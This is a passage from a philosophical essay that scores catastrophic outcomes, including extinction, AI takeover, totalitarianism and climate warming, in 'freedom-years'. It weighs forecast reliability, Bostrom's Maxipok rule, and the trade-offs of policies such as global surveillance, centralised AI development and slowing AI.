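The evidence that anyone can forecast these risks is weak. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. This is only a weak reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because participants who did better on the short-run questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-run risk than the others.

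Discussion didn't bring the two sides together either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of argument, with rewards for persuading others, barely changed anyone's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions that can't be checked for decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts and superforecasters agreed where there was plenty of past data, as on the extent of global warming, and diverged on unprecedented events. A permanent world dictatorship has no precedent, so forecasts of one would probably diverge as well.

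Even the wording of a question can greatly change the estimates people give. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested this.

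*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes from problems of this kind that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts at all. That seems right for a figure like 3.7%. But the essay also observes that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions, which requires a rough judgement of probability. Someone who refuses to estimate probabilities can still rank outcomes by how bad they would be, but can't say which one governments should spend more money on preventing.

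The published totals also imply values for *b*. If Ord's 1 in 6 were a risk of extinction in every century, *b* would be about 1 in 550 a year, and the loss from extinction would fall to about 550 freedom-years. The superforecasters' 1% by 2100 would imply a *b* of about 1 in 7,800 a year.

### When to leave two outcomes unranked

A ranking can be a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. This is better than inventing a difference between them. The table collects the estimates from the scoring sections, with *b* set to 1 in 100,000 and extinction scored on the total view. The losses don't include the chance that an outcome later ends in extinction.

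| | Equal weights, all time | Mostly options, all time | Equal weights, first 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100,000 | 100,000 | 9,500 |
| AI rule with few options | 24,700 | 23,500 | 4,900 |
| AI rule in comfort | 17,800 | 7,100 | 3,500 |
| Totalitarian world regime | 4,300 | 3,600 | 1,060 |
| Gradual loss to AI, people poor | 4,200 | 3,800 | 940 |
| Collapse | 3,600 | 4,500 | 1,160 |
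| Gradual loss to AI, people comfortable | 2,100 | 1,000 | 470 |
| Warming of 5°C or more | 620 | 830 | 460 |
| Warming of about 3°C | 59 | 76 | 48 |

We can rank some pairs even if we distrust the totals. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as bad in every respect and worse in at least one. The totalitarian regime scores worse than 3°C of warming on all three components of freedom, and on the earlier estimates it is more likely to last to any given date. It is therefore worse whatever the weights and the value of *b*. AI rule with few options also dominates comfortable AI rule, since it scores worse on freedom and the two have equal exit rates.

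The totalitarian regime, collapse and the poorer version of gradual loss should stay unranked, because their order is different in each column and the ranges behind the estimates overlap almost completely.

Comfortable AI rule looks much worse than the totalitarian regime, mainly because of the earlier guess that AI rule has a 50% chance of being extremely durable and the regime only 10%. If both had the same chances of lasting, the regime would be worse, because it takes away more freedom each year. Ranking the two is therefore justified only if the evidence for the difference in durability is convincing.

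Different views about values need separate rankings. On a wide person-affecting view, extinction costs about 40 freedom-years, which puts it below even 3°C of warming. Many people will see that as a reason to doubt the view, or to doubt that freedom is all that matters. Averaging this view with the total view doesn't settle the question, because the view with the larger numbers almost always determines most of the result. Someone who gave the total view a 1% chance of being right would get an average of about 1,040 freedom-years, and 1,000 of those would come from the total view, which they thought was almost certainly wrong.

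Tiny probabilities, which worried Tarsney, cause a similar problem. Suppose *b* is only 1 in a billion, and add a 1 in 10,000 chance that a totalitarian regime's exit rate is also 1 in a billion. That possibility alone adds 50,000 years to the regime's expected duration, nearly five times as much as all the other possibilities together. If dropping every scenario below 1%, as in the earlier test, makes two outcomes swap places in the ranking, it is better to leave them unranked and name the scenario responsible.

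### Checks to run on any ranking

- Find out whether it ranks outcomes by badness, expected loss or the effect of more effort. Its author may have calculated one and drawn conclusions about another.
- Look up what counts as a catastrophe and by what date. Two figures are comparable only if both match.
- See what is missing. Several well-known lists have no entry for lasting dictatorship, which doesn't mean that anyone has shown it to be unlikely.
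- Make sure no outcome appears twice, once as a cause and once as an end state.
- Check that every row uses the same baseline, time horizon and background end rate. Then make *b* a hundred times larger and see whether the order holds.
- Ask whether each risk is per year, per century or for all time, the confusion that Thorstad criticised.
- Ask whether a "20% reduction" is relative or absolute. It could mean a fall from 10% to 8% or from 30% to 10%.
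- Be suspicious of the top entry if its estimate is also the most uncertain. Suppose ten risks are all really 1 in 1,000, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in one direction or the other. The highest of the ten will usually be about 30 times too high, and the ranking will put it first purely because of the error.

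## Choosing what to do when a measure lowers one risk and raises another

A ranking of outcomes shows how bad each disaster would be, but most large measures change the chances of several disasters at once. To score a measure, we multiply each change in probability by the loss from that outcome and add the results. Suppose a treaty cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and raises the chance of a totalitarian world regime by 1 point. Using the losses in the ranking table, the lower extinction risk reduces the expected loss by 100 freedom-years and the higher regime risk adds 43, so the treaty is worth signing. If the regime would be the very durable kind, with a loss of about 73,000 freedom-years, the higher regime risk adds 727 instead, and we should refuse the treaty even though extinction is still the worse outcome.

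### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok that avoids most of this arithmetic. Under this rule, anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule treats all OK outcomes alike, so it doesn't account for whether a measure would make the surviving future somewhat more or less free.

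In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi trace the rule to an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, nearly all possible futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, and nothing we do can produce one in between. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that a society good enough to survive may not drift towards the best one. An immortal world dictator, for example, might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might refuse to learn it in case it changed his mind. Great wealth doesn't guarantee progress towards the best society either, because people who had run out of selfish uses for their money might spend the rest on an ideal such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

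The value of a future may have an upper limit low enough that nearly any decent future would come close to it. An unspoilt Earth with a hundred billion happy, free people does sound close to ideal. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures could therefore still differ enormously in how bad they are.

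The last argument is that the best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other, which would make every future that missed it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. Even if it is true, several groups might divide up space, and only some of them might use their share well. If those groups held 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, rather than nearly all or almost none of it.

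Dichotomy is even harder to believe when applied to freedom, because a regime can leave people with 20%, 50% or 95% of their baseline freedom, and it can last ten years or a hundred thousand.

Another possible defence of Maxipok, that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, supports the narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. That rule gives little reason to prevent an AI takeover, because the AI might continue civilisation without us.

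### Splitting a measure's value in two

MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 means without the measure and 1 means with it. If a catastrophe is worth zero,

change in value = (*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>)*K*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>(*K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>0</sub>)

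The value of a measure has two parts, the gain from making catastrophe less likely and the change in how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided. Maxipok is based only on the first part.

The earlier example of a strong world government shows how this can go wrong. The government removes the 1% risk of extinction, which raises *P* from 0.99 to 1, but it also makes the future 5% less valuable at all later times, which lowers *K* from 1 to 0.95. The gain is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the loss is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05, for a net change of −0.04. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government.

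The answer reverses when the original risk exceeds 5%. If a 20% risk from other causes would remain either way, the government has to remove only 4 percentage points of risk, because the loss occurs only in the 80% of futures that survive those other causes.

The comparison depends heavily on whether the loss of freedom really applies "at all later times". With the usual background end rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, removing a 1% risk of extinction saves 1,000 freedom-years. A government that takes 5% of people's freedom eliminates that many only if it lasts 20,000 years on average, which means an exit rate of about 1 in 25,000 a year. If its exit rate were 1 in 1,000, the loss would be only about 50 freedom-years, and the trade would look well worth making. But if Caplan is right that a single world state would carry a 25% chance of long-lasting totalitarianism, the expected loss from that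 risk alone would exceed 1,000 freedom-years.

On a wide person-affecting view, extinction would eliminate only about forty freedom-years, so removing a 1% risk of it saves 0.4 freedom-years in expectation. On this view, a government that lasted more than eight years would do more harm than good.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and its defenders say that a counterexample can't refute a rule of thumb, because showing that better actions exist doesn't help anyone find them. They judge Maxipok by whether people who follow it choose better than people who follow some other simple rule.

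Defenders can also use a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most lock-ins that steer us away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok already means trying to avoid them.

Another defence is that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should shape the next ten thousand years. Trying to settle that question could start a conflict.

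The dispute often makes no difference. In an EA Forum *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt observed that much of the work people do affects both whether we survive and how good the future will be if we do. Preventing a war between great powers is one example.

*Beyond Maxipok* keeps the rule and adds a second aim of bringing the world closer to "good reflective governance". A society with such governance makes decisions well enough to notice and correct its own mistakes, so it would tend to keep that governance once it had it. The essay warns against committing to any particular version yet, because a system that lacks something essential could become just as permanent. For now it favours aims such as truth-seeking and cooperation, which make a good system more likely without fixing its design.

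These defences seem right when a measure's side effects are small or unknown, but they fail when a side effect is large and easy to foresee, as with the world government. Someone who can see that a measure would permanently take 5% of everyone's freedom has no reason to ignore that loss for the sake of a simple rule.

### Four real proposals

The table applies the test to four proposals, using invented figures for their benefits and the earlier estimates for losses. It assumes that half of AI takeovers kill everyone and half leave people in comfort, for an average loss of 58,900 freedom-years. The last two columns show how much a measure could raise the chance of a world dictatorship before it did more harm than good. The loss is 4,300 freedom-years under an average totalitarian regime and 40,000 under one in which AI enforces fixed aims.

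| Measure and assumed benefit | Freedom-years saved | Direct cost | Break-even, average regime | Break-even, AI-enforced regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide surveillance cuts extinction risk by 0.5 points | 500 | 50 | 10 points | 1.1 points |
| Centralised AI development cuts takeover risk by 1 point | 589 | None assumed | 14 points | 1.5 points |
| Slowing AI by ten years cuts takeover risk by 0.1 points | 59 | 15 | 1.0 points | 0.11 points |
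| Strict climate policy prevents a quarter of the harm from 3°C | 49 | 3 | 1.1 points | 0.11 points |

**Worldwide surveillance.** Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have built them at home from glass, metal and batteries. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments can stop almost every individual who attempts a mass attack and resolve the most dangerous conflicts between states.

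Bostrom imagines closing the first gap by having everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. If the tags cost $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives us a reason to build the system, and that the reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He doesn't conclude that we should, since other reasons might outweigh this one.

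The table's estimate of the direct loss of freedom assumes that surveillance takes away 10% of people's freedom for 500 years. The larger danger is that a dictator who captured the system would be unusually hard to remove, because everyone would wear a tag, including officials, whose loss of faith undermined earlier totalitarian regimes. This makes the last column more relevant than the direct loss. Surveillance would also do little about a weapon that made it safe for a state to strike first, since that danger comes from governments. Narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory equipment and checking the backgrounds of people who use it, would give some of the protection with much less of the risk.

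If AI development were centralised in a single project, that project wouldn't have to race against rivals, so it could stop and fix problems. But Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that if AI rapidly improves itself, whoever controls the project could end up as something like a world government, and even a democratic country in that position might become autocratic.

The essay argues for versions of the project that divide power. One country could lead while several companies share the work, a coalition of democracies could run the project together, or the project could be fully global. Countries outside the project could also keep some bargaining power through the chip industry, which depends on firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. These safeguards matter a lot if the table is roughly right, because a project that lowered takeover risk by 1 point but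 raised the chance of an AI-enforced dictatorship by 2 points would be a mistake.

Slowing AI would sacrifice little freedom compared with what is at stake. If advanced AI would double people's freedom, a ten-year delay would lose ten years of freedom at today's level, or five freedom-years at the baseline level. If AI would also have removed every other extinction risk, ten more years of exposure to those risks would lose another ten freedom-years. Reducing takeover risk by only 0.03 points would make up for both losses.

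Slowing AI without helping someone worse is harder. If one country slows down, another may overtake it, and governments can't easily police improvements in software. Forethought is somewhat hopeful because leaders in both Washington and Beijing have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months. Each could also watch the other and respond, for example by limiting how many power stations it builds for as long as the other does. But according to the table, an extra 0.11% chance of an AI-enforced dictatorship would be enough to cancel the benefit of the delay.

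The direct harm from strict limits on emissions, estimated earlier, is small compared with the benefit. Cutting emissions early can also avoid harsher limits later, as the German court argued. Ordinary climate laws therefore pass the test easily.

The philosopher Ross Mittiga thinks that climate change may be a continuing emergency in which governments can legitimately use powers that would normally be authoritarian. Schmidt and Barrett reply that few theorists think a state can become legitimate just by doing enough good, and that a permanent state of emergency is an obvious route to lasting dictatorship. They add that rule by emergency decree might not even help the climate, since authoritarian governments have a poor environmental record. The only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found that democracies do better.

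### Would the future swamp the present?

The same arithmetic can justify appalling restrictions on freedom, even though the theory began as a defence of it. Halving everyone's freedom for a century loses 50 freedom-years, which is what we save by cutting the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. If the background end rate were 1 in a billion a year, cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 20 million would be enough to make up for the loss.

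Schmidt calls this the Swamping Objection. He accepts some restrictions, such as limits on emissions, but thinks excessive sacrifices will rarely be necessary, for two reasons.

His first reason, which he calls General Convergence, is that freedom now tends to produce freedom later. Institutions persist, and free societies are better at learning and at correcting mistakes. Defending liberal institutions also makes it less likely that a dictator will use AI to lock in other values. Communist promises that a few years of repression would lead to a free society have not been fulfilled.

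Protecting present freedoms to preserve future ones is good advice about constitutions, but it doesn't hold in every case. Most autocracies since 1946 have fallen within decades, so a loss of freedom usually isn't permanent. Some present freedoms also reduce later ones, such as the freedom to burn coal or to publish instructions for making a pathogen. Schmidt claims only that the best long-term options are usually fairly good in the short term, so short-term and long-term interests can still conflict in the unusual cases where the stakes are highest.

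Schmidt's second reason, Risk Convergence, is that most measures against catastrophe also protect people alive today. A pandemic or nuclear war could happen soon and would take away an enormous amount of freedom. He cites Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that reducing catastrophic risk already passes the US government's cost-benefit tests, even without counting future generations. A contributor to *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* estimates that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% risk of everyone in the country dying, or about $3 million for each expected death avoided.

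Schmidt adds an argument from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that if people could no longer have children, many of the things we do now, from medical research to writing novels, would lose much of their point. A safer future therefore makes our present options better. Schmidt concedes that the argument no longer applies once the risk is so low that nobody's plans depend on it.

Risk Convergence justifies precautions that people today would want for their own sake. It can't justify another trillion dollars of spending, or another restriction, when nearly all the benefit goes to people who aren't born yet. It is weakest for measures like universal surveillance, because people alive now would lose their privacy immediately and might never face the danger that surveillance is meant to prevent.

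The two convergences make severe conflicts less common, but forbidding any act requires rights or some other moral limit. Longtermists can accept such limits. Greaves and MacAskill say that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, provided that no serious moral constraint stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* points out that even someone who thinks certain acts are always wrong could accept this. The principle therefore doesn't permit crushing present freedom, but it leaves open which constraints are serious and whether a large enough danger could override them. It seems wise to settle those limits before an emergency, because during one the people who want more power will also be estimating the danger.

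### Acting when we are unsure

Because estimates of these risks are so poor, a measure that we can correct is often the better choice. Three rules help with this. The first is to keep options open by postponing any choice that would rule others out. The second is to prefer reversible steps, which let us act now and undo the action later. The third is to give a measure an expiry date, so that it ends unless somebody decides to renew it.

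To see why reversibility is valuable, suppose a new institution is equally likely to save 100 freedom-years or destroy 120, and people will know which after twenty years. If they can never abolish it, its expected value is −10 and we should reject it. If they can abolish it after a twenty-year trial that destroys at most 5 freedom-years, its expected value is at least +47.5. The chance of success is the same in both cases. The second is better only because it leaves the decision to later people, who, as Schmidt argues, will probably know more than we do.

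Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements. Its members opened negotiations on permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Its essay recommends temporary terms for AI projects, the rights of AI systems and the ownership of resources in space. The essay also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, since AI may speed up change.

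An expiry date is useful only if the government has a real chance of losing the vote on renewal. Suppose the world government needs a new mandate every twenty years. If it has an even chance of losing each vote, it lasts forty years on average, and people can keep it for longer if the danger continues. If it controls the media and wins 99.9% of the time, it lasts about 17,000 years, not far short of the point where it does more harm than good.

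A step can also be reversible in law but not in practice. Parliament can quickly repeal a surveillance law, but the cameras and recordings will still exist, and so will an agency with thousands of employees who want to keep their jobs.

### When keeping options open is dangerous

A world where any laboratory is allowed to design a deadlier virus has more options than a world where none is, but using that option once could remove nearly all the others. When an option is this dangerous, we should close it and make it hard to reopen.

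Waiting also adds risk while a danger continues. If a new technology adds a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, studying the problem for ten years loses about 1,000 freedom-years. The delay is worthwhile only if what people learn improves their decision by more than that. Postponing a decision also works only if everyone who could make it agrees to wait. A country that refuses to claim resources in space, for example, may leave them to a rival that will keep them forever.

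Emergency powers are the hardest case. Bostrom notes that a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, might leave only days or hours to respond, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build. One answer is to build the system in advance and leave it switched off until it is needed to stop an attack, but a future tyrant could then switch it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would help, as long as the tyrant couldn't take over all of them.

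Expiry dates can also be dangerous if they apply to the wrong things. Under Jefferson's rule, legal protection for freedom of speech would end every 19 years unless the government of the day renewed it, so a government that wanted to silence its critics could let the protection lapse. Expiry dates suit the powers that governments acquire, but the limits on those powers should stay in force until people deliberately change them.
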